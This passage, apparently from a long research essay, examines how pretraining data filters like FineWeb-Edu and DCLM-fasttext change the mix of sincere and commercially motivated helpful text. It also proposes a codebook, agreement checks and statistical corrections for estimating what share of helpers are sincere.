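| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Organisations' news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
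| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Q&A forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| FAQs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Each filter kept about 15% of the tokens, so these shares also show roughly how much of each format it kept. About half of all Q&A forum text passed DCLM-fasttext, compared with less than 4% of product page text.

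The filters differ most in how they treat conversation. FineWeb-Edu cuts the share of comment sections and forums by almost half, while DCLM-fasttext raises it by half. Shum and colleagues found the same pattern in the websites each filter selected. The largest sources after FineWeb-Edu filtering included Wikipedia, Wikisource and Britannica. The top three after DCLM-fasttext filtering were Physics Forums, the mathematics section of Stack Exchange, and Reddit, which supplied 0.53% of the selected text, at least eight times its share of a random sample. DCLM-fasttext can lower a page's score for the word "Comment" and still select more conversation, because much forum writing consists of questions and answers.

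FineWeb-Edu filters out nearly all user reviews because they teach little of what a textbook would. Many of these reviews are written to help strangers, such as a guest's warning about a hotel's broken lift, and others are disguised sales copy.

The DCLM-fasttext filter nearly triples the share of creative writing. Narrators can state characters' motives outright, so a model trained on the filtered text may see motives explained more often than one trained on the unfiltered web. The figures don't show whether those stories contain more sincere helpers or more schemers.

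### The ratio after filtering

The ratio of peer to organisational text uses the same nine formats as before. After filtering with FineWeb-Edu, comment sections (4.4%), tutorials (6.7%) and Q&A forums (1.2%) add up to 12.3% peer text, and the six organisational formats add up to 9.7%, a ratio of 1.27. After filtering with DCLM-fasttext, the peer formats add up to 20.1% and the organisational formats to 6.3%, a ratio of 3.19.

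FineWeb-Edu barely changes the peer share, which is 12.7% before filtering, but it halves the organisational share, so the ratio of peer to organisational text doubles. DCLM-fasttext cuts the organisational share by more than two-thirds and raises the peer share by more than half.

If every peer were sincere and every organisation were performing, the sincere share of this text would rise from 39% to 56% under FineWeb-Edu and to 76% under DCLM-fasttext. But choosing different groups changed the unfiltered ratio by a factor of eight, so the filtered ratios need the same checks.

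| Choice | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine formats, grouped as above | 0.64 | 1.27 | 3.19 |
| Comment sections left out | 0.22 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| Tutorials counted as organisational | 0.39 | 0.34 | 1.32 |
| Only product pages and spam counted as organisational | 0.93 | 2.67 | 4.79 |
| Product pages left out | 1.49 | 2.20 | 5.74 |
| Personal blogs counted as peer help | 1.78 | 2.94 | 7.32 |

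The ratio rises under DCLM-fasttext in every row, by a factor of between 3.4 and 5.6. The size of its lead over FineWeb-Edu is less robust. With comment sections included, DCLM-fasttext's ratio is 2.5 times as high as FineWeb-Edu's, but without them it is only 1.5 times as high, and the two filters leave almost the same share of peer text (7.7% and 7.9%). Most of the difference between the filters therefore comes from how much open discussion they keep.

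The case that FineWeb-Edu moves the corpus toward peers depends on how many tutorials come from people like a retired joiner with a free woodworking course, rather than from organisations like a cookery site funded by advertising. If tutorials count as organisational, the ratio falls slightly, from 0.39 to 0.34, because the filter increases tutorials more than any other peer format.

Developers can also set the balance of formats directly. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on random mixes of formats and used the results to predict the mix that would do best on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The predicted mix includes 20.3% tutorials, 5.3% product pages and almost no spam. Its peer-to-organisational ratio is 3.8, higher than after either filter. If tutorials count as organisational, the ratio drops to 0.32, so uncertainty about who wrote them matters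 even more here. Combining this mix with a similar one for topics, and using FineWeb-Edu to choose pages within each category, raised the average benchmark score from 54.2% to 56.2%. Developers therefore have a reason to change the mix of helpers even if they only care about better scores.

### Selection within a format

Format shares show how much forum text a filter keeps, but not which threads. Wettig and colleagues measured how much the choice of individual pages matters for benchmark scores. They calculated the mix of topics and formats that each filter produces, then trained new models on randomly chosen pages in the same mix. Any remaining gain had to come from the mix, since the filter no longer selected the individual pages.

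The mix of topics and formats recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain over unfiltered text, but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. The mix of formats alone recovered 33% and 16%, respectively. Most of DCLM-fasttext's benefit therefore comes from choosing particular pages within a category, which the table of format shares can't show.

The 84% refers to benchmark scores, so format shares may still miss part of FineWeb-Edu's effect on helpers. A filter can change the voices in a corpus without changing the answers to science questions. The same experiment also measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text, on a sample of the unfiltered corpus. This measure is closer to the text itself. A model trained on unfiltered text had a perplexity of 12.1. Training on pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu raised it to 14.7, while training on random pages in the same mix raised it only to 12.9. The mix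 therefore accounts for about 31% of FineWeb-Edu's increase, and for about 21% of DCLM-fasttext's. These percentages are rough because perplexity effects don't simply add up, but they suggest that both filters change the text mainly by selecting within categories.

The apparent gain in sincere help could disappear if filters favor less sincere threads within a format. With the invented values used earlier, including 80% sincerity among peers, the sincere share rises from 58% before filtering to 66% after FineWeb-Edu and 73% after DCLM-fasttext. This assumes that a filter's choice of threads within a forum is unrelated to motive. If the threads that DCLM-fasttext picks were only 62% sincere instead of 80%, the share would fall back to 58%. For FineWeb-Edu, a drop to 69% would have the same effect.

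DCLM-fasttext scores text by its resemblance to questions and answers, so the discussions it keeps probably contain more help and fewer arguments than the ones it discards. If most of that help is sincere, the filter raises the sincere share by more than the format counts suggest. No published study appears to have compared helpers' motives before and after filtering within a single format.

### Commercial pages in the top tier

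An audit of another corpus shows that filters do let commercial writing through. Nemotron-CC is a version of Common Crawl whose documents are sorted into five quality tiers by several classifiers working together. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) labelled 10,000 documents from each tier with a small language model that rates 18 properties separately, including commercial bias.

Higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but the "high" tier still contained documents with heavy commercial bias, and some that were pure marketing. Others had little information or were incomplete. Idahl and colleagues conclude that a single quality score can hide such faults. They make the same point about educational ratings, because a document can have both high educational value and heavy commercial bias. A mattress company's careful guide to back pain would be an example.

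Samples of 10,000 are large enough to measure even uncommon problems. If 5% of a tier were heavily commercial, the sampling error would be less than half a percentage point. The labels are the weaker part of the audit, because the researchers checked them against another language model's answers rather than people's. The audit also covers only visible bias, so it can show that performing helpers remain in the top tier but can't count them.

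### Whose help gets through

Filters also change the subjects on which people help each other. In Wettig and colleagues' corpus, pages about social life, which includes family, friends and relationships, make up 4.8% of the tokens. FineWeb-Edu reduces this to 1.3% and raises science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8%, about twelve times the share left for social life. DCLM-fasttext leaves social life almost unchanged, at 4.4%.

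Someone who explains photosynthesis to a stranger and someone who writes to console a bereaved stranger may both be sincere, but FineWeb-Edu is far more likely to keep the explanation. After filtering, the share of helpers who are sincere might stay the same while the sincere ones that remain are much more like teachers. That could matter as much as the share itself to someone who wants an assistant to care about its users, because care is often easier to recognise in a condolence letter than in a lesson.

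*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected websites whose creators describe themselves, then ran ten quality and English-language filters from earlier research on them to see whose pages remained. Wettig and colleagues summarise the study as measuring how filters amplify or suppress people's writing by topic, region and occupation. Occupation is the closest of these to motive, because an estate agent and a hospice volunteer usually have different reasons to give advice, but it is still a rough guide. Some people write on their "about" pages why they started the site, so researchers could extend the method by checking whether filters keep pages by people who wanted to help as often as pages by people who wanted customers. Stated reasons can be false, but they would be better evidence of motive than a job title.

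The length of the selected pages also matters when counting helpful characters. Shum and colleagues found that documents averaged about 3,500 characters of text in a random sample, 5,100 after FineWeb-Edu filtering and 2,500 after DCLM-fasttext filtering. For the same amount of text, DCLM-fasttext therefore supplies about twice as many documents as FineWeb-Edu, and probably a wider range of writers.

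### Newer filters and rewritten pages

Recent training recipes still rely on both filters, often with additions. *EngGPT2* uses FineWeb-Edu pages crawled between 2021 and 2025. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DCLM classifier with a new one, whose examples of quality are synthetic text and pages that a language model rated as educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared the OpenHermes and ELI5 reference set with one made from the highest-scoring pages in its own corpus.

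Chatbots complicate these choices because a filter that gives high scores to text resembling GPT-4 conversations will probably also give high scores to web pages that a chatbot wrote, and crawls since 2023 contain many of them. Some of these pages are honest explanations and others are low-quality articles produced to attract clicks, but they have the same even, helpful tone. Wettig and colleagues' counts come from an earlier web, so the same filter might select a rather different set of helpful characters from a newer crawl.

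Filters that use no reference set of good writing could also shift the balance. To build one such filter, PreSelect, Shum and colleagues took six language models of known ability and looked for pages that the more capable models predicted better than the weaker ones did. They then trained a fastText classifier to find similar pages. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on PreSelect's selection averaged 33.4% on their main benchmarks, compared with 31.2% for one trained on DCLM-fasttext's. PreSelect, too, seems to select against shops, since "Product" and "Shipping" were among the words that lowered a page's score most. Several of its largest sources after Wikipedia were collections of amateur fiction.

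Some recipes go further and have a model rewrite the pages. Idahl and colleagues cite BeyondWeb, a 2025 project that reported 7.7 times faster training from systematically rephrasing documents. They also suggest that labels like theirs could help developers decide which documents to rephrase and which to discard.

Filtering leaves the text of the pages it keeps unchanged, but rewriting can remove the evidence of whether a helper is sincere or performing. A model that rewrites the thread as a tidy explanation may drop the line in which the volunteer came back the next day to ask whether the new cable had worked, which was the best evidence of sincerity on the page. It may also drop the affiliate reviewer's note about commission. Both pages would then read as if the same pleasant assistant had written them. How often this happens is unknown and would depend on the rewriting model's instructions,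 but it could be measured by comparing labels on the same pages before and after rewriting.

### Sincere help or help in the right style

An optimistic interpretation of the higher ratios is that filtered training data contains more sincere helpers than the raw web. Filters remove much of the openly promotional text, and DCLM-fasttext replaces part of it with people answering each other's questions for free. Another interpretation is that filters select for a style of writing, so peers become better represented only when they happen to write in that style.

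The two explanations make different predictions about formats that have only the style or only the motive. FAQ pages are organisational but consist of questions and answers, and their share more than doubles, from 0.4% to 0.9%. If DCLM-fasttext selected for peers, that share should have shrunk along with that of product pages. User reviews come mostly from ordinary people but seldom answer a question, and their share falls from 1.9% to 1.2%.

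Under DCLM-fasttext, press releases and similar announcements fall from 3.4% to 0.6%, and journalists' articles fall from 9.0% to 3.9%. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same reference set and examined the pages with the most extreme scores. It suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news, and other text that isn't in question-and-answer form, as low quality. Some of the fall in press releases may therefore have little to do with self-promotion.

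Customer support pages fit this pattern less well. They offer help in plain language, yet their share falls from 0.8% to 0.3%. This may be because troubleshooting guides read more like manuals than conversations, but this explanation is post hoc, and the category is small enough for classification errors to matter. The evidence is clearer for FineWeb-Edu, which cuts the share of forums and quadruples that of knowledge articles, as a filter for textbook style would.

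The style of a text explains the changes better than its writer's motive does. FineWeb-Edu selects polished text, but "polished" describes DCLM-fasttext's selections poorly, since that filter keeps Reddit threads and amateur stories. It selects something closer to conversational explanation. Peers write a lot of that, so the sincere share may well rise as a by-product, and the large fall in product pages makes some rise plausible.

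A filter for explanatory style removes the shop page that lists prices and advertises free delivery, but it can keep the seller who writes like a patient friend. Filtering may therefore reduce the number of performing helpers but leave those that are harder to tell from sincere ones. The remaining performers would also sound more like an assistant, and in *Story Imprinting*, characters who sounded more like an assistant had more influence over the finished model.

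## Labelling the motive behind a helpful text

Format counts show where people help, but estimating the sincere share requires reading the text to find out why each of them does it. Social scientists use a codebook to help several readers, called coders, judge texts in the same way. A codebook is a set of rules that lists the possible labels and the evidence each one requires. The codebook below is a proposal for labelling helpful-seeming characters.

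### A codebook for motive

For each passage, the coder takes four steps:

1. Find the helpful act, such as advice, a warning or a favour. A passage without one drops out of the count.
2. Identify the helper, who may be the author or someone the author describes. A passage with two helpers gets two records, because their motives can differ.
3. Record any evidence of motive, copying the exact words.
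4. Choose a label: sincere, performing, mixed or undeterminable.

Most of the work is in the third step. The table lists five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example that suggests care | Example that suggests another motive |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | "I had no one to ask when this happened to me" | "Glad to help, and please leave five stars" |
| Gain to the helper | Turns down payment | Earns a commission |
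| Cost borne | Gives up a sale to warn a customer | Stops helping once it takes any effort |
| Conduct when unobserved | Leaves a neighbour food without signing the note | Is kind to patients only when the manager is there |
| Later revelation | A diary shows that the helper lay awake worrying | A letter shows that the helper wanted the inheritance |

Stated reasons come first because they cost nothing to fake. A later revelation can overrule everything above it.

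The label "sincere" requires evidence of care and no evidence of another motive, while "mixed" requires evidence of both care and another motive. Mixed cases count towards the sincere share because a sincere helper is defined as someone who helps at least partly out of care. They keep a separate label so that anyone with a stricter definition can recalculate the share.

"Performing" is the hardest label to justify because it means the helper doesn't care, and a text rarely proves that. Being paid doesn't prove it either. Under a strict codebook, coders would use the label only if the helper admits to not caring, betrays the person being helped, or stops helping when the reward stops. Under a looser one, they would use it whenever the helper visibly gains and shows no sign of care. Suppose that of 100 helpers, 20 show some care, 10 clearly have only another motive, 40 are paid and show nothing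 else, and 30 give no clue. Under the strict rule, the 40 paid helpers are undeterminable, and 67% of the labelled helpers are sincere (20 of 30). Under the looser rule, those 40 count as performing, and the sincere share is 29% (20 of 70). A team would need to choose a rule before coding starts and publish both figures.

Here is an invented passage from a blog:

> When our spaniel needed surgery, I spent three weekends reading pet insurance policies so that you don't have to. I earn a small fee if you sign up through my links. If your dog is over ten, though, skip all of them and put the money in a savings account.

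The helper is the blogger, and the helpful act is the advice. The stated reason, "so that you don't have to", is a stock phrase and therefore weak evidence of motive. The fee is a gain. The three weekends are a doubtful cost, because the blogger needed a policy anyway, but telling owners of old dogs not to buy one gives up fees, so the best label is "mixed". A second coder might object that this candour wins the trust of owners of younger dogs and so earns back the lost fees. The codebook should set a rule for such cases in advance, such as counting advice as a cost whenever the helper would have earned more from that particular reader by staying silent.

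The other passage comes from the third chapter of an invented novel:

> Every Tuesday Mr Hale walked two miles to do Mrs Orme's accounts, and he would not take so much as a cup of tea for it.

A coder with only this excerpt would choose "sincere", because Mr Hale gives something up and refuses even a trivial gain. But in chapter nineteen, Mrs Orme's nephew discovers that Mr Hale has been moving her savings into his own account, so a coder with the whole book would choose "performing".

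### How far coders agree

If two people apply the codebook separately and often disagree, the labels depend on who assigned them. The simplest check is the percentage of passages on which they agree, but this can mislead, because two coders who labelled every passage "sincere" without reading it would agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa, which Essential-Web used for its page labels, corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

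Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each label. Suppose that Ana and Ben label 100 passages, with mixed cases counted as sincere. Ana chooses sincere 60 times, performing 20 times and undeterminable 20 times. Ben's totals are 50, 20 and 30. If both had handed out their labels at random in these proportions, they would agree on "sincere" for 30% of passages (0.6 × 0.5), on "performing" for 4% and on "undeterminable" for 6%, which makes 40% in all. If they actually agree on 70%, then:

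κ = (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

They have achieved half of the agreement that chance left available.

A study of fake hotel reviews shows how low kappa can fall when people judge sincerity. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) asked three students to pick out the fakes among 160 reviews, half of which were genuine. The highest kappa between any two students was 0.12. The published scores imply that this pair agreed on about 67% of the reviews, compared with the 63% expected by chance.

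Essential-Web's human annotators had much higher kappas, but they were labelling more visible properties, such as subject and format. Matching those kappas would be a good result for coders of motive. Coders can improve their agreement by discussing the passages they labelled differently, tightening the rules and then labelling new passages. Requiring them to quote their evidence should also help, because it shows whether they disagree about what the text contains or about what it implies.

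A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, since coders may share a mistake. All three of Ott and colleagues' students were too trusting, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake when half of them were. A majority vote caught only 24% of the fakes. Calling a review fake whenever any one student suspected it caught 61%, but also mislabelled 40% of the genuine reviews. If coders of motive are equally trusting, a majority vote will undercount performing helpers, so a team should publish each coder's labels as well as the combined ones.

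### Applying a codebook to billions of pages

Human coders can read thousands of passages, but a pretraining corpus has billions of pages. Idahl and colleagues, whose propella-1 labels revealed marketing in the top tier of Nemotron-CC, have shown how to apply a long codebook at that scale. Their codebook is about 8,000 words long and lists the permitted answers for each of the 18 properties, with examples and rules for borderline cases.

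The researchers had several leading language models use the full codebook to label a varied sample of documents in 57 languages. They labelled a few documents by hand because the commercial models' content filters refused them. They then trained three small models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to produce the same labels from a much shorter prompt. The software restricts the models to permitted answers, so the format of the results doesn't need checking.

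The largest of the three models labels 27 documents a second on one H100 chip, or a million in about ten hours. In one run, 3,936 older chips labelled about 500 million documents in roughly three and a half hours. The public release contains just over three billion sets of labels.

Commercial bias is the property closest to motive. The codebook defines it as the degree to which commercial interests affect a document's objectivity and usefulness, and divides it into five levels.

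| Level | Description | Example in the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| None | No commercial influence | Academic papers |
| Minimal | Some commercial context, but an objective tone | Balanced product reviews |
| Moderate | A mix of information and promotion | Company blogs with useful information |
| Heavy | Mainly promotion, with some information | Marketing articles disguised as information |
| Pure marketing | Nothing of value beyond promotion | Sales pages |

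The scale covers only one kind of performance. An affiliate's article about charging cables would probably rate as moderate or heavy. The trickster who offers free help with a laptop has nothing for sale, so a transcript of the call could rate as "none". So could a forum post by someone who only wants to climb the rankings. The lowest level therefore includes some of the worst performers along with sincere volunteers. The scale can also make a sincere helper look suspect. The pet insurance blogger would probably rate as moderate despite giving up fees for the reader's sake. The rating is most useful as evidence for the codebook's "gain to the helper" row, which labellers can weigh with other evidence before choosing a label.

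Idahl and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 documents by comparing their answers with those of Gemini-3-Pro, a much larger model, rather than with people's answers. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.779 overall, which is an average of three different measures of agreement rather than a percentage of correct answers. For graded properties such as commercial bias, the measure is a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. On a five-level scale, confusing "none" with "pure marketing" counts sixteen times as heavily as confusing "none" with "minimal".

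The researchers warn that the small models and their reference may share biases, since both derive from leading language models. They add that such models tend to favour answers like their own. The risk of shared bias is greater for motive than for a property such as document length. If every model treats warm wording as sincere, the models will agree with each other and still mislabel the patient, friendly seller.

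The release also doesn't cover the unfiltered English web. More than three-quarters of its labels describe web pages in six other European languages, and its English crawl is the high-quality portion of Nemotron-CC, about 156 million already filtered documents. The labels therefore can't show how much commercial bias the English web had before filters removed some of it.

A team adapting the method to motive would have to label each helper rather than each document. It could ask the model to quote its evidence before choosing a label, as human coders would. The team would also need a test set whose labels don't come from another model.

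### Detecting insincerity when the truth is known

The best available test sets come from deception research, where the investigators know who lied. Performing doesn't require lying, but if readers can't detect an outright lie in a text, they are unlikely to detect a hidden motive from wording alone.

Fake reviews are the closest match to this subject, because their writers pretend to help travellers and do it for money. Ott and colleagues paid 400 people a dollar each to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and write a glowing review as if they had been a guest. They compared these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels, leaving out reviews by first-time reviewers, which seemed more likely to be fake. Three students tried to tell the real reviews from the fake ones and were right 53%, 57% and 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.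 *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports that people did slightly better on a later set of negative reviews, with 61% accuracy against 57% on the positive ones.

Ott and colleagues' best classifier, which combined counts of words and short phrases with psychological word categories, was nearly 90% accurate. But the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fakes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, so a classifier could score well by learning how each group writes, without detecting the lies that people miss. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) point out this flaw in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* and note that about a quarter of the studies in their field used these reviews or a later extension of them.

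Their own analysis covers 25 years of research and pools 3,653 classifiers tested on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4%, where chance is 50%. Testing a classifier on a dataset other than the one it was trained on lowered accuracy by another 4.7 percentage points on average, and some earlier studies found that accuracy fell to chance when the subject changed. Large language models, which most studies had only prompted, scored 1.2 points lower than simple statistical models. Smaller language models trained for the task scored 3.5 points higher than the statistical models. The literature search ended in March 2025, so these figures are out of date for current models.

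Messages between allies are a harder test. Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate in private, promise each other support and sometimes attack the ally they promised to help. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published 17,289 messages from twelve games. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Fewer than 5% of the messages were lies, and not all of these concerned promises of help. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted the lies by type and found that deceptive moves made up less than 1.7% of all messages.

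Researchers score this task with macro F1, the average of a classifier's F1 scores on lies and on truthful messages. The players themselves scored 0.58 in the original study. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reached 0.60 with a small classifier that uses the message's wording, some linguistic features and the state of the game. Both scores are poor, because lies are so rare that a program that called every message truthful would score about 0.49.

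Human judgment looks even worse in a later set of games, reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). Players sent each other 2,276 messages, of which 45 were deliberate lies. Recipients suspected 162 messages and were right about five. Picking 162 at random would have caught about three. The same players also exchanged messages with Cicero, an AI system built to play Diplomacy. They suspected 14% of its messages, twice the rate for people's, although people broke more of their commitments than Cicero did. Their suspicion seems to have depended more on who sent a message than on what the sender later did, which is a reason to hide a helper's name and job from coders on at least some passages.

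In one test, showing a model the earlier conversation barely helped it tell lies from truths, even though a motive often shows in how someone behaves over time. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) used 2,384 messages from Avalon, a game of hidden roles in which both sides have reasons to lie. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by then an old model, labelled each message with and without the preceding dialogue. The dialogue raised accuracy from 38% to 70%, but mainly because the model called more messages truthful, and 82% of all the messages were. Balanced accuracy, which gives lies and truths equal weight, rose only from 0.520 to 0.525, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers themselves had trouble labelling the messages.

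Current models may well do better than these results, particularly on long texts where the evidence is scattered. But even a better model can't find evidence that isn't in the text. Any of the four people could have given a single line of advice to try another cable, so the right label for it is "undeterminable".

Kuwar and colleagues used a method that treats confirmed lies as known cases and everything else as unlabelled, without assuming that the rest is honest. This suits the study of motive, because some performers confess or get caught, but no one can certify that the other helpers are sincere. However, the method needs an estimate of how common lies are, which Kuwar and colleagues set at 5%. For helpers, the equivalent figure is roughly what the measurement is supposed to discover. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) addressed the corresponding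 problem for fake reviews.

### What people do when the reward runs out

Behaviour can be better evidence of motive than wording. If someone helps only for a reward, the help should stop once they have it. Websites that award badges for reaching a target record what each user did before and after, so they provide many chances to check this.

*Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The site awards its Electorate badge to users who vote on 600 questions and its Civic Duty badge to those who cast 300 votes of any kind. The researchers lined up users' records by the day they won a badge. Voting rose substantially in the days before that and then fell almost at once to near its usual level.

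Their mathematical model explains why this could reveal motive. Each user has a preferred mix of activities, including time away from the site, and pays a cost for departing from it. A badge is worth some of that cost, and more so as it gets closer. After the user wins it, departing from the preferred mix brings no further benefit, so behaviour returns to what the user would have done anyway. That suggests a simple estimate:

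share of activity due to the reward = 1 − (rate after the reward ÷ rate before it)

Someone who posted ten answers a week before winning a prize and six a week afterwards would have written 40% of the earlier answers for the prize.

Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, found a statistical trap in this approach. Users are more likely to cross a target on one of their busy days, so activity seems to peak on the day of the award even if they don't care about the badge. For a large target and steady habits, they proved that:

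expected activity on the award day = average + (variance ÷ average)

If a user casts 20 votes on half of all days, at random, and none on the others, the average is 10 and the variance is 100. The formula therefore gives 20 votes for the award day, twice the average, because this user can reach the target only on a day with 20 votes. Any estimate should therefore leave out the award day.

Hoernle and colleagues then fitted a separate pattern to each of 6,916 users who won the Electorate badge between 2017 and 2019. About 21% voted much more before the award and almost stopped afterwards. Another 42% didn't change at all, and the remaining 37% fell in between. The rise that Anderson and colleagues saw in the average may thus have come largely from a minority. Voting among this minority also dropped further than the earlier model predicts, to below their preferred level, so the simple estimate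 exaggerates the effect of the reward. Behaviour from well before users started pursuing the badge is a better baseline. *Determining Impact of Social Media Badges* (2017) describes a user whose editing increased when the site introduced a badge for it and returned to its previous rate once the user had won it. The paper cautions that no record shows what such users would have done without the badge.

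None of this yet measures helpful writing, because the badges rewarded votes, and a vote leaves no text for a model to learn from. Anderson and colleagues found that people answered questions at a fairly stable rate before and after earning either badge, but neither badge rewarded answers. A study of helpers would need a reward for answering that ends or runs out, such as a payment scheme that a site cancels, so that researchers could compare the same people's answers before and after.

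A person who stops answering the day the payments end was probably working for the money, although illness or boredom can look the same in a single record. Continuing would be weaker evidence of motive, because the person may care about strangers or have some other reason. In a survey of 70 Stack Overflow users, Hoernle and colleagues found that 87% took part to increase their own knowledge, 69% to contribute to the community, 50% to raise their reputation score and 24% to win badges. These figures are only a rough guide, because users could choose several reasons and the respondents were volunteers who each received $10. Still, they suggest that many people who ignore badges are partly serving themselves.

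Such records could help test a codebook if used with care. A team could collect answers by people who stopped answering when the reward ended and by people who continued, remove the names and dates, and check whether coders or a language model can tell the two groups apart. If they can't, labels based on wording alone deserve little trust for that kind of text.

### Motives that a story reveals later

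A narrator can establish a character's motive with a certainty that no website record provides. If a reliable narrator says that Mr Hale visited Mrs Orme for her savings, there is nothing more to discover about why he went. Many plots depend on withholding the motive. For example, the reader may learn late in the story that a generous uncle wants the estate, or that a rude doctor has been secretly paying a patient's rent.

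Coders who see only an excerpt will get such characters wrong. In plots that depend on betrayal, they will mistake the deceiver for a sincere helper, because the deceiver has to look kind until the truth comes out. Coders therefore need whole books, which is a problem for automatic labelling. The propella-1 models can take in about 64,000 tokens at once, while a novel of 100,000 words has roughly 130,000. A model with a longer context window could read the whole book, or one with a shorter window could keep a record of each helper and revise it chapter by chapter. Narrators can also lie or be mistaken, so the codebook should have coders note who reveals the motive and whether the rest of the book supports it.

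The label for the whole book may still not describe what a language model learns from it, because developers often cut long documents into pieces for training. A piece that contains Mr Hale's Tuesday visits may not contain the theft, and from that piece alone the model learns about a kind man who does an old woman's accounts. A team should therefore record two labels for each fictional helper, one based on the excerpt and one on the complete story.

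Comparing the two labels would also show how often coders misjudge a helper's motive from an excerpt. If coders call 200 helpers sincere after reading single chapters, and the complete books show that 30 of them are performing, then 15% of the "sincere" labels were wrong. This error rate couldn't be applied to forums or product pages, because novelists like surprises and hide their characters' motives more often than real people hide their own. It would be most useful for correcting counts of helpers in fiction.

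The game Diplomacy offers a partial counterpart among real people. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016) released a dataset of game records in which two players exchange messages and help each other over several turns. Half of these alliances end in betrayal and half last. Coders could read only the friendly turns and guess which players would betray their allies, as they would with the early chapters of a novel. However, a betrayal is weaker evidence of insincerity than a narrator's statement, because a player may have meant every offer of help until attacking became worthwhile.

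## From classifier labels to an estimated share

When a model labels millions of helpers, the fraction it labels sincere usually differs from the true share, because the model rarely mislabels equal numbers of sincere and performing helpers. Statisticians have had a correction for this since the 1970s, but it requires knowing how often the classifier errs, which is hard to establish when the labels describe motive.

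### Correcting a raw count

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 helpers are sincere and 500 are performing, leaving aside for now any whose motive can't be determined. If a classifier labels 80% of the sincere helpers as sincere (its true-positive rate) but also 40% of the performing ones (its false-positive rate), it labels 400 + 200 = 600 helpers as sincere. The raw count then gives a sincere share of 60% when the true share is 50%, and labelling a billion helpers in the same proportions would still give 60%.

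In general:

observed share = true-positive rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.6 − 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5, or 50%.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews that paper. Machine-learning researchers often call the estimator the adjusted count method. *AuAu* (2026) uses it to audit language models for authoritarian leanings, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to models that grade other models' answers.

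The estimate is very sensitive to the error rates. If the false-positive rate were 0.5, the same 60% of labels would imply a true share of 33%. If it were 0.3, the true share would be 60%, and the raw count would be right because the 120 sincere helpers and 120 performing helpers that the classifier mislabelled would cancel out. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that such cancellation can make a classifier look better than it is. If only 30% of the helpers in a corpus were sincere, the same classifier would label 45% as sincere.

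Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. In the example, a false-positive rate of 0.65 would make the estimated share negative. Edwards and colleagues point out that no true share could have produced such data, so unless sampling error explains the result, the assumed rates must be wrong for that population.

### Why similar rates make the estimate imprecise

Edwards and colleagues give an example that uses a much better test than any classifier of motive. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. A separate validation study estimated the test's true-positive rate at 94% and its false-positive rate at 3%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the validation study, which included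 only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

The main problem for a classifier of motive is the small gap between the two rates. The formula divides by that gap, so the smaller it is, the more any error in the rates distorts the estimated share. The table assumes a true share of 50%, unlimited machine labels, and error rates estimated from 100 sincere and 100 performing helpers whose motives are known. The classifier labels 60% of helpers as sincere in every row.

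| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Gap | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 41% to 59% |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 35% to 65% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0% to 100% |

Halving the gap roughly doubles the width of the interval, and offsetting this takes about four times as many known cases. Deception research suggests how large the gap might be for a classifier of motive. Loconte and colleagues found an average accuracy of 74%, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.49 on a test in which half the texts are lies. The drop in accuracy they found on unfamiliar datasets would reduce the gap to about 0.39, close to the second row.

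### Error rates from another genre

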